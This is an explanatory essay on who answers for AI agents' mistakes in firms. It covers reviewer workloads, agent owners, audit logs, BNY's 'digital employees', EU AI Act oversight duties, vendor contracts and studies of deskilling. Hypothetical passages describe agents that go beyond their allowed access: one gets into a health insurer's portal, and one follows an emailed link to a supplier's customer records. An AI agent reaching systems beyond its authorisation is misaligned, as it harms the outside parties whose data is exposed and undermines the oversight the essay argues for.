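The reviewer who approved 400 of the invoice agent's memos in a seven-and-a-half-hour day had 67.5 seconds for each. At three minutes each, there would have been time for only 150. At the agent's error rate of 1.33%, about five of the 400 memos would be wrong, so it is no surprise that the reviewer missed one. The reviewer still has to explain what they did with that memo, but the manager who set the target answers for the lack of time. If nobody asked for 400 and the reviewer rushed to leave early, more of the responsibility falls on the reviewer. In either case, the head of accounts has to explain why the system accepted the 151st approval without a warning.

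Suppose the head of accounts leaves and the firm records a successor as the new owner of an agent. The successor can't explain limits they didn't set and may never have seen. It would be unreasonable to blame them for a wrong payment in their first week, but after three months they have had time to review the limits, and leaving them unchanged is their own decision. The firm can make this fair by requiring the successor to accept the agent explicitly, after a handover that covers its error rates, permissions and known failures. Until then, the executive who made the transfer answers for the agent, and the firm can return it to preparing memos without emailing anyone.

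A vendor update may have caused the change in the agent's behavior, but the vendor's terms may leave the customer to bear the loss. Inside the firm, the technical owner has to explain whether anyone knew the update was coming, whether the firm could have stayed on the old version, and how soon a test showed the difference. The agent's owner has to explain why the agent had enough authority to cause a significant loss in one night. If both took reasonable precautions and could not have detected the change, neither deserves blame.

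An update can also change who checks an agent's work. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of coding agents, gives two examples. Starting with a certain version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews the agent's actions by default instead of the user on some subscription plans, though not on Enterprise plans. In September 2026, GitHub announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer sign off on approvals. GitHub left that option off by default, so someone at the customer has to turn it on and can be asked why, whereas no one at the customer makes that decision when an update changes the default.

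The purchasing department's agent corrects prices on purchase orders and may change a price by up to 25% without approval. A supplier emails to say that pump seals cost £56, not £46, and the agent amends the order. The invoice agent then receives a bill for 400 seals at £56 and finds that it matches the order. A clerk sees the match and signs, and the manufacturer overpays by £4,000.

Both agents followed their rules. The invoice agent's check had worked because a buyer had agreed the price in the order, and it became worthless once a supplier could change the order by email. The purchasing owner should answer for allowing those changes and for not telling accounts. The head of accounts should answer for trusting orders without checking who had last edited them. Whoever manages both should answer for having nobody in charge of the whole process from order to payment.

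Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted maps of the agents and tools each agent connects to, so they could see how far a failure might spread. A map that showed only which agents exchange messages would miss this case, because these two agents affect each other only through a shared database. The manufacturer should therefore also list which records each agent can change and which agents rely on those records.

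### What a log must hold

A firm can't make any of these judgements unless it can reconstruct what happened. Farrag and Saber examined what records coding agents leave behind. They compared the documentation for four products (GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) with 18 policy documents from seven providers, mostly terms of service. For each of nine events in a program change, from assigning the task to deploying the new version, they asked who may act, who acted and under what identity, who has to check, who bears the consequences and what record remains.

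The providers' terms generally make the customer responsible for output, and many expressly require the customer to check it. None of the terms ties this duty to a particular event, and the researchers found no documented record that would show the customer had checked the output. GitHub's audit log, for example, keeps a record of each submitted review for 180 days but doesn't distinguish an approval from a review that only leaves a comment. The web page for the change normally shows who approved it, but neither record shows what the approver looked at.

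The identity in a record can also be misleading. GitHub lists Copilot as the author of its changes and the employee who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to reviewers under the employee's own account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them. Cursor offers a product that evaluates low-risk changes and approves them itself, although Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions. Someone who reads the record later can't tell whether a person or the product made the judgement.

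The study also supports holding accountable whoever configures the controls. It lists 15 mechanisms that block work until it is checked, and customers can switch off, leave off or get permission to bypass 13 of them. So when an unchecked change causes damage, someone at the firm has usually either decided how strict the controls would be or failed to decide.

Farrag and Saber studied documents rather than what developers do, and they found no dispute whose outcome depended on a missing record. Other readers re-tested eight of the study's claims that something was undocumented and refuted five, which shows how hard such claims are to establish. Farrag and Saber do cite evidence from real projects by Peralta and colleagues, who inspected 717 changes written by agents. Of the accepted changes, 5.5% had no visible trace of anyone interacting with them, though somebody may still have read them.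 Of the rejected changes, 33.1% had no visible reason for the rejection.

The governance staff whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted a record of the agent's inputs and outputs, the steps it took, the permissions it had at the time and how it had proved its identity. In the researchers' separate survey of 370 executives, 76.1% rated transparent audit trails as critical or highly critical, and 80.2% said the same of automatic blocks on agents that break policy. Some interviewees also valued the model's written reasoning, which helps find faults but is weaker evidence than the record of its commands.

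To trace the pump seals payment to particular people, the manufacturer's log would need to hold:

- the invoice, the memo and every document the agent opened
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools, and who approved each change to them
- the account the agent ran under, its permissions at that moment and who granted them
- any data that another agent supplied or altered
- what the clerk could see, which files the clerk opened and what the clerk decided
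- who the owner and technical owner were on that date

Even this doesn't prove that the clerk read the delivery note. Farrag and Saber acknowledge the view that a compulsory record of checking would be evidence of compliance rather than judgement. The manufacturer can get somewhat better evidence by having the clerk type in the quantity from the delivery note instead of ticking a box.

The firm also has to keep the log long enough for an audit. If it kept approvals for only 180 days, the record for a payment made on 10 March would be deleted on 6 September, months before a year-end audit. The finance director can test the arrangement by picking ten old payments and asking someone outside accounts to work out who decided what.

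### BNY's digital employees

BNY, a large American bank, has included some of its agents in its management structure. Its *AI In the Next Phase* (2025) describes more than 100 "digital employees" with their own credentials and supervisors, and its *Annual Report 2025* puts the number at 134. Each digital employee can consist of several agents working together. BNY's chief executive told Axios that each has a login and an email address so that it can use the bank's systems as a person would (*This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*, 2025).

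Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, gives the fullest description of the bank's digital employees in *The Making of a Frontier Firm*. Each digital employee has a number in the staff directory and a human supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Before an idea becomes a working agent, it passes through 16 steps of review boards, compliance checks and model risk assessments. BNY's talent department is developing a formal process for deciding when to use a digital employee instead of a person, with scorecards and a procedure for retiring old versions.

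One of BNY's agents repairs addresses on international payments. It works out, for instance, whether "York" is in Britain, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the correction to a person for review. BNY kept the job narrow to make the agent easier to trust and audit. Checks that took five or six minutes now take less than 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. These figures don't measure how many wrong corrections the reviewers miss.

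Separate logins help with accountability because the bank can tell from its records what the agent did and what its supervisor did. Having a supervisor also means someone is expected to review the agent's work. But reviewing output is only part of answering for it, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the supervisor, the process owner or someone else would answer for a serious loss. The experiment by Wiles and colleagues suggests that listing agents in the staff directory may also make reviewers less careful.

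Microsoft also describes a disagreement between the payments agent's team and its reviewers. The reviewers kept sending back some of the agent's responses, and the team concluded that the responses were right and the reviewers were used to the old way of working. It addressed this through coaching, recalibration and retraining. The team may well have been correct, but a team that wants its agent to succeed isn't the best judge of whether the reviewers are mistaken. Independent risk staff should settle such questions.

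### Registers and agents without an owner

A firm can only assign owners to agents it knows about. Most of the practitioners in Elsayed and Jones's study thought firms need to start with a register that lists every agent with its owner, location and status. They also wanted each agent to have a card with its purpose, its level of autonomy, the systems it connects to and evidence that it has no more access than it needs. The researchers designed a sample card but didn't test whether it helps.

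Even a simple count of agents can be wrong. The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* reports that a BNY executive said the bank had 160 digital employees, while PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) gives about 140. BNY's annual report reports 160 "enterprise AI solutions", so the executive may have been thinking of those.

Microsoft has the problem on a much larger scale, with hundreds of thousands of agents, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026). Microsoft's register automatically collects each agent's owner, intended users, lifecycle stage and the platform it was built on. Administrators use it to find unused, duplicate or ownerless agents. Microsoft sells the same software to other firms for $15 per user per month, so its account is partly an advertisement,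 though Microsoft admits the system is unfinished.

Agents usually lose their owners when people leave the firm. The register identifies agents without owners, and Microsoft says an administrator can then assign a new owner, block the agent or delete it. Automatic deletion suits personal agents, but the manufacturer can't delete its invoice agent just because the head of accounts has resigned. For agents that belong to teams, Microsoft's IT department requires people to confirm periodically that they are still accountable. It also registers professionally built agents and expects them to comply with its policies within 14 days. In its experience, agents mostly fall out of compliance when the policies change.

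The amount of review depends on what an agent can do. Microsoft's employees can build agents without review if the agents only retrieve information, but agents that take actions and appear in the company's catalogue need checks on security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI. One group manages the agents, another manages their identities, and a third handles security, compliance and governance. A product manager told Redmond Channel Partner that the technology had been easier than getting IT, security and the business teams to meet weekly and make decisions from the same facts.

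A register can name an owner for every agent and still be wrong about who is in charge. An administrator can assign 500 ownerless agents to one department head in an afternoon, and that person may not know that most of them exist. The manufacturer should count an agent as owned only when its owner has accepted it and can describe what it is allowed to do.

### How many agents one person can answer for

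No source here gives a tested limit on how many agents one person can own, and BNY's accounts don't give the number of digital employees per supervisor. A firm can estimate its own limit from the hours each agent requires. Suppose the owner of a payment agent spends six hours a month reading error samples, dealing with incidents and deciding on permissions. An owner who can spend half of a 150-hour month on this work could manage 12 such agents. If an agent that only searches documents needs 15 minutes a month, the same person could manage 300 of those.

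Those averages hold only when nothing unusual happens. If the vendor replaces the model behind all 12 payment agents on the same day, and each retest takes two days of the owner's time, the owner has 24 working days of retesting to do at once. The firm has to stagger the updates, give the owner help or cut the agents' authority until somebody has tested them. Poor agents also take more of the owner's time than good ones. ITPro reports that in Asana's survey, six in ten office workers who manage agents said that confidently wrong output made their jobs harder.

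Some firms put a single executive, such as a chief AI officer, in charge of all their AI, although ITPro cites a 2025 Wharton finding that a third of enterprises had no individual in such a role. An executive with 2,000 agents can answer for whether each one has a competent owner with enough time to oversee it. The finance director would still have to ask the head of accounts why the manufacturer paid for 40 missing pump seals.

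## What law and regulators require

The manufacturer's responsibility chart shows who explains a wrong payment to the finance director, but nobody outside the firm has agreed to it, so a supplier who loses money because of something the agent wrote can still claim against the company.

The best-known ruling on a claim of this kind is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page with the correct rule. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

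The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was misleading, that the airline had been careless, that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot, and that relying on it caused a financial loss. The claim succeeded on every point, and the tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

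The case carries little formal weight. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline produced neither the contract terms it relied on nor any account of how the chatbot worked. In a message to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the law academic Hedley (2024) describes a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, sees the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That continuity is a good reason to expect other courts to agree with the result, since few people would think an airline could disown a mistake in a printed leaflet.

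Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. The ruling did not make the airline liable for every mistake the chatbot might make. A firm that could produce its test results, error rates and corrections could argue that it had taken reasonable care, though it might still lose.

### From a customer's chatbot to an internal agent

Air Canada owed a duty of care because of its relationship with a customer, but many of an internal agent's mistakes involve no such relationship. When the invoice agent recommended paying £1,840 for pump seals that never arrived, it misled only the manufacturer. The manufacturer lost its own money, so nobody has a claim against it, though it may have one against the supplier.

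The agent's emails are closer to the Canadian case. Suppose the agent tells a supplier that the manufacturer has approved a £30,000 invoice, and the supplier relies on this to ship the next order on credit. The manufacturer would struggle to argue that the agent wrote the email on its own initiative. It might do better to argue that the supplier, as a business, should have checked, or that their contract says which statements count as approval.

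Employees can rely on an internal agent too. An article in the National Law Review discusses an agent that answers questions about leave from a company email address, with a corporate signature. The article leaves open whether such an agent could commit the employer to a leave arrangement as a human manager could. *Moffatt* is of limited help because the tribunal dealt with misleading information, not with who has authority to make promises for a company.

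According to the same article, the employee who deployed an agent for a task is responsible for its mistakes. A firm can adopt this rule internally, but it will not protect the firm from claims by outsiders. In common-law countries an employer is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, so the supplier would still claim against the manufacturer.

### Which internal agents the EU's oversight rules cover

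The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, and the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 4, quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Computer says you're hired, fired, promoted*, covers recruitment and the management of workers, including AI used to filter applications, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and monitor or evaluate their performance.

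Matching invoices is not on the list. Nor is writing code, as Farrag and Saber point out. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples that show where the line runs:

| Internal use | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Ranking applicants for recruiters, who can override the ranking | High-risk |
| Assigning shifts using workers' punctuality and ratings | High-risk |
| Sharing out a law firm's work using a score for associates' behaviour | High-risk |
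| Scheduling interviews | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Compiling attendance records without scoring anyone | Exempt, as a preparatory task |
| Answering new employees' questions about company policy | Outside, unless it affects terms of work or feeds into evaluations |
| Tracking parcels and reporting labelling mistakes to an employee | Outside |

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human sign-off doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. One example is a background-check tool that labels some applicants "high risk". A caseworker formally reviews each file, but the Commission counts the tool as high-risk because the label heavily influences who goes forward in practice. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* says the key issue is whether the system materially influences the decision. The Commission published the draft for consultation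 on 19 May 2026 (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The guidelines are its interpretation of the Act, and a court could disagree.

The manufacturer records how many planted errors each clerk catches when reviewing the invoice agent's work. If it gave those figures to an AI system that scored the clerks or assigned invoices to them, point 4 would probably cover that system, even if the invoice agent stayed the same. The law would then regulate that system more strictly than the invoice agent.

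### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the official text as amended in July 2026. This article is mainly a duty on the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system or has it developed. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
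- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 26(2) also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it on them. Deployers that have reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of these duties.

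A large firm may have both sets of duties. For example, if it builds a hiring agent on a vendor's model and puts it into service under its own name, it is both a provider and a deployer. It must then design a way to stop the agent and find someone competent to use it.

A firm must do more than name an overseer to comply with Article 26(2). A recruiter who may not reject the agent's ranking lacks authority, and one who has never learned how it handles unusual careers lacks competence. The article does not mention time, so a firm could name a well-trained recruiter with full authority and then send them 400 applications a day. A regulator could object that this recruiter lacks "necessary support", but would have to argue that the phrase covers workload.

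The requirement on automation bias is weaker still, because overseers who are aware of the bias can still miss errors. A provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, while the deployer sets the workload that makes overseers careless. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this division of duties, arguing that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing the duty.

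Rules that assume a person can step in at a clear moment also fit agents poorly. Baum and colleagues argue that this model of oversight came from systems with identifiable decision points, whereas an agent may take many small actions that cause harm only in combination. A hiring agent might reply slowly to one applicant, offer another an inconvenient interview time and ask a third for extra documents. No single action would prompt an overseer to press the stop button, even if the agent treated older applicants this way every time. Baum and colleagues think setting the agent's limits in advance, with conditions for handing over to a person, is arguably in line with Article 14. The firm would still need to examine results across many applicants to find the pattern.

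### When the duties apply

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, citing delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring and managing workers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

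The Act also exempts systems already in service on the starting date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that introduces a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the oversight duties until the agent's design changes significantly. That may happen soon, because vendors often replace their models and a new model might well count as a significant change.

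Article 4 already requires providers and deployers of AI, including low-risk agents, to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. This applies to the manufacturer if it uses its agent in the EU. The July amendment makes clear that providers and deployers need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy, so a suitable training course could be enough even if clerks don't catch more errors afterwards.

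### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and last updated it in June. The guidance is written specifically for agents and has four parts: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling end users to act responsibly.

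IMDA recommends dividing responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security teams and users. In its example, an agent system at the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner answers for whether the system is appropriate and properly overseen. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers monitor changes to the model, and subject specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it.

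IMDA's advice on approval is more concrete than anything in the AI Act. It recommends that a person approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and that approval requests be short enough to understand. If the approver is unreachable, the system should refuse by default. Firms should also audit the approvals, for instance by tracking how often and how quickly people override the agent. IMDA suggests that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though people would also rarely override a good agent.

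One of IMDA's case studies describes X0PA, a Singaporean recruitment software company that gives recruiters matching scores with reasons and keeps human approval at shortlisting and final selection. IMDA presents this as good practice. But in the EU, a system that scores and ranks applicants would ordinarily be high-risk even with those approvals, and the law would require other measures too.

The lawyer Chan explains in *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm that copied PwC's four roles into a document but gave nobody time to perform them would break no rule in the framework. But if the firm were sued for negligence, the claimant could point to published guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

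### Named people in finance

For 15 years, American banks used supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 to test and govern their models. The three federal banking agencies replaced it in April 2026. According to *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, and clear roles and responsibilities. But it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it.

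Detailed guidance therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an agent that reads the model's score and drafts a decision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the general expectations for banks' risk management and governance still apply to the agent. An examiner could ask who supervises it, but the bank has to work out what supervision would be adequate. The agencies have said they plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

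Britain attaches duties to individuals much more directly. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank, insurer or other regulated firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, the regulator can act against that manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

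The statement names a manager, but the regulator judges what that manager did. In 2018, TSB's move to a new computer platform left many customers unable to use their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB properly managed its reliance on the supplier. The case did not involve an AI agent, but a senior manager who accepted a vendor's assurances about an agent without testing them would be open to the same criticism. A manager who had commissioned tests, read the error rates and limited the agent's authority would have a good defence even if the agent then failed.

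Executives' certification of accounts covers more than finance. If the manufacturer's shares were listed in New York, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 would require its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual report. They would have to state that, to their knowledge, the report contained no materially untrue statement, that they were responsible for the firm's internal controls, and that they had evaluated the controls over its disclosures. A clerk's sign-off on payments is one of those internal controls.

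Executives don't need to know about the 40 pump seals, because £1,840 is too small to make a large company's accounts misleading. But if planted errors showed that clerks missed most of the agent's mistakes, executives could not rely on the 10,000 approvals a month alone, and would have to ask whether other checks would catch an error large enough to matter. The criminal penalties depend on what the executive knew, and reach 20 years in prison for a wilfully false certificate. Many executives first ask the managers below them to sign similar statements. Those signatures record who vouched for each control, but the managers don't know whether a control works if nobody has tested it.

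### What vendor contracts pass back

Standard contracts mostly prevent a firm that has to answer to customers and regulators from recovering its losses from the vendor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools, with two researchers reading them independently. The terms typically give users the rights to what the tool produces and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

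OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's Copilot terms require users to ensure that its suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms cap the company's total liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater.

Some terms also require an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other side's losses. Replit's users must cover losses their use of the platform causes Replit. OpenAI offers its enterprise customers some protection against certain claims about output, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety, filtering or citation features. An engineer who switches off a filter to make an agent faster could unknowingly cancel the firm's protection, so the technical owner needs to know what the contract says before changing such a setting.

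Treude's main criticism is that the terms count whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the tool, however little the user was involved. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggestion, but it fits poorly when an agent runs overnight, even though the customer chose to let it.

These were published standard terms in February 2026, and several are for consumers. A large firm can often negotiate better terms. IMDA advises firms to settle security, performance and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. However, an agreement between the two companies does not bind a job applicant or supplier who is not a party to it.

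In practice, the customer's duty to check output mostly determines who bears the loss, rather than ensuring that the customer checks, because no record shows whether it did. A firm that checks nothing may never hear from its vendor about it, and will learn the clause's effect only when it tries to recover its money.

### What a firm owes outsiders

An agent can also harm people who have no contract or other dealings with the firm. For example, an agent might get into a health insurer's data portal, and the firm running the agent might not tell the insurer for two months.

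Data breach laws are poorly suited to this situation. They usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach. Under Australia's scheme, for instance, that organisation must tell the regulator and the people affected if a breach of personal information is likely to cause serious harm. It can't do so until it knows about the breach, and the company running the agent may be the only one that knows. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents immediately, but only for high-risk systems, which don't normally include agents that do research or write code.

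Other branches of law also leave gaps. Offences such as unauthorised access under Britain's Computer Misuse Act require a person who knew the access was unauthorised, and there may be no such person when an agent gains access on its own. A negligence claim compensates for harm, so it gives a company little reason to come forward when the effects are minor.

A firm should therefore do more than the law requires. It should tell the affected organisation what the agent opened, changed or copied, and do so while that organisation still has its logs and can still fix the weakness. Early notice will cause the firm some embarrassment, but a delay leaves the other organisation exposed to anyone else who finds the same weakness.

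Suppose the manufacturer's agent follows a link in a supplier's email, reaches the supplier's customer records through a faulty login page, and reads the prices that competitors pay. Under the manufacturer's responsibility chart, the duty manager can stop the agent and the technical owner can preserve the trace, but nobody is assigned to telephone the supplier. The firm could give that task to the head of accounts, with a deadline of 24 hours. The head of accounts would need permission to call before the lawyers decide whether the firm is liable.

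## Keeping knowledge of the work among employees

The head of accounts can phone a supplier and explain what the agent did only if somebody at the manufacturer still understands how the firm handles invoices. The experts who mark the agent's memos and the clerks who sign off payments depend on the same understanding. It is part of the firm's *institutional knowledge*, which is what its people know about how they do its work and why. At the manufacturer this includes:

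- Written rules, such as the £25,000 limit on what one clerk may release. A new employee can read these on the first day.
- Unwritten skill, such as seeing that an invoice is odd although it breaks no rule. One supplier of castings always bills about six weeks late, because it waits for its foundry to confirm the weights. A clerk who knows this will wonder about a castings invoice that arrives two days after the delivery.
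- Knowing whom to ask. Nobody in accounts could have recognised the signature on the delivery note for the pump seals, but a clerk who knew the supervisor at the second site could have phoned.

An agent can have every written rule and still lack the fact that settles a case. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates security alerts at a large university. Two doctoral students worked there as analysts for about 14 months and built the agent from what they learned on shift. In the last four months, their colleagues could choose to use it, and the researchers examined 108 of the colleagues' cases. The agent labeled 40 of the alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 had the same cause, a device opening a tunnel to the internet through the company Cloudflare. Each alert looked suspicious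 on its own, but the analysts knew that students at this university often set up such tunnels. None of the systems the agent could search contained that information.

The researchers did not independently check whether the 26 alerts were harmless. An intruder could open the same kind of tunnel, and an analyst who has dismissed 14 of them will probably dismiss the next. Unwritten knowledge can be wrong or out of date, so a firm has reason to test it as well as keep it.

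### How a firm could lose the ability to judge its agent

The worry about agents and expertise rests on a short argument:

1. Judging an agent's work takes people who know the work.
2. People keep that knowledge by doing the work.
3. Agents take over the doing.
4. So the firm gradually loses the ability to evaluate its agents and answer for what they do.

Some evaluation tasks, such as checking sums, take little knowledge of the work. But the manufacturer needed experienced clerks to agree on the answers in its reference set and decide what counts as proof of delivery. The university researchers also relied on experienced staff. They gave the agent only to analysts whom managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the job, so that they would be more likely to catch its mistakes.

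How much of the work an agent takes over depends on the tool and on the people using it. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 45 security analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' systems for attacks. Over ten months from May 2023, the analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4. They mostly asked it to explain or write computer commands (31% of queries) or to improve their writing (22%). Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. CSIRO, the Australian science agency that analysed the data, presents this in its news release *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) as evidence that AI can support human expertise without replacing it.

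That is a fair description of how these analysts used a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about agents. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and the analysts were told not to give it sensitive data, so it had little basis for a verdict. Eleven of the 45 analysts sent more than four-fifths of the queries. The study also didn't measure skill. An analyst who asks what a command does may learn the answer or may ask again next week, and the number of queries doesn't show which. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data and analysts' own accounts of their experience, but finding out whether they had lost any skill would also require testing them without the chatbot.

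The university's agent took over much more. It searched the logs, identified the device and its owner, and drafted the report. Analysts used all or part of its text in 91% of cases, but accepted its verdict in only 67%, and in 34 of the 108 cases they deleted the action it recommended. They let the agent gather the evidence but still made the decisions. However, these analysts had learned the job by gathering evidence themselves, and a newcomer who starts with the agent will not have that experience.

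The most disputable claim in the argument is that people need to do the work to keep their knowledge of it. Employees won't forget a written payment limit just because an agent applies it. Skills that aren't written down are more likely to fade, and the best measurements of that come from medicine.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

In a colonoscopy, doctors examine the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies that doctors did *without* it in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795)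 and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. *The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026) reports that other researchers disputed the causal interpretation in published letters, and that one commentary noted that the number of procedures nearly doubled over the period, which might have left doctors more rushed. The journal also published a correction that restored the reason for each patient's colonoscopy, a missing factor, to the analysis.

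That factor matters a good deal. In Norwegian data from another study, doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 56% of patients they were monitoring after an earlier polyp or cancer, but in only 30% of patients who came because of symptoms. If Polish patients were similar, the share of monitored patients would have had to fall by more than 20 percentage points to explain the whole drop. A smaller change in the mix could still explain part of it.

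The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested the question more directly. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the AI, then with it, then after taking it away.

| Group | Measure | Before AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |
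| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappears when the analysis accounts for differences between individual doctors, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

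Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed no deskilling, but this does not show that none occurred. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The two studies make it plausible that some doctors lose skill within months, but do not establish how large the loss usually is.

Both results apply only loosely to accounting work. A doctor using this AI still steers the camera and watches the screen throughout, so a clerk whose agent does the entire job gets far less practice and might lose skill faster. But spotting a faint growth in a moving picture is a visual skill, whereas a clerk has time to look up a purchase order. The studies are most useful to a firm as a model for measuring whether its own employees are losing skill. The researchers in both countries had results from before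 the AI arrived and later measured the same people's work without it. A firm that starts measuring a year after it releases an agent has no earlier results for comparison.

### People who learn with AI from the start

Newcomers who rely on AI may never learn to do the work themselves. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites two experiments. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who relied on AI to learn an unfamiliar code library gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code by themselves. Bastani and colleagues gave high school students an AI tutor with no restrictions on how much it would help. The students solved more practice problems while they had the tutor, but after losing it they scored below classmates who had never used it.

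These results apply best to a trainee learning to match invoices and provide little evidence about a clerk with 15 years' experience. The students' AI tutor had no safeguards, so the result doesn't show that every kind of AI help prevents learning. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while they had the AI and showed no significant loss afterwards, which may be because they were still doing the whole procedure. A trainee clerk could likewise use an agent that highlights a mismatch in the quantities and leaves the clerk to work out the cause.

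Firms may also be taking on fewer trainees. Bauer cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of payroll records covering 4.6 million American workers. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, and by roughly 20% among software developers. The first figure was 13% in an earlier version of the study. Payroll records don't measure skill, and a fall across whole occupations doesn't show why any one firm hired fewer juniors. Whatever the cause, if the manufacturer hires no clerks this year, in ten years it will have none with ten years' experience unless it recruits them from a firm that kept training people.

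In a BCG survey that Singh, Ghosh and Dai cite, about half of business leaders said they had already observed deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. These answers are impressions, and BCG sells advice on adopting AI. Managers may also be slow to notice their own departments losing skill, because the agent's memos look just as good after the clerks have forgotten how to write them.

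### How much practice keeps a skill steady

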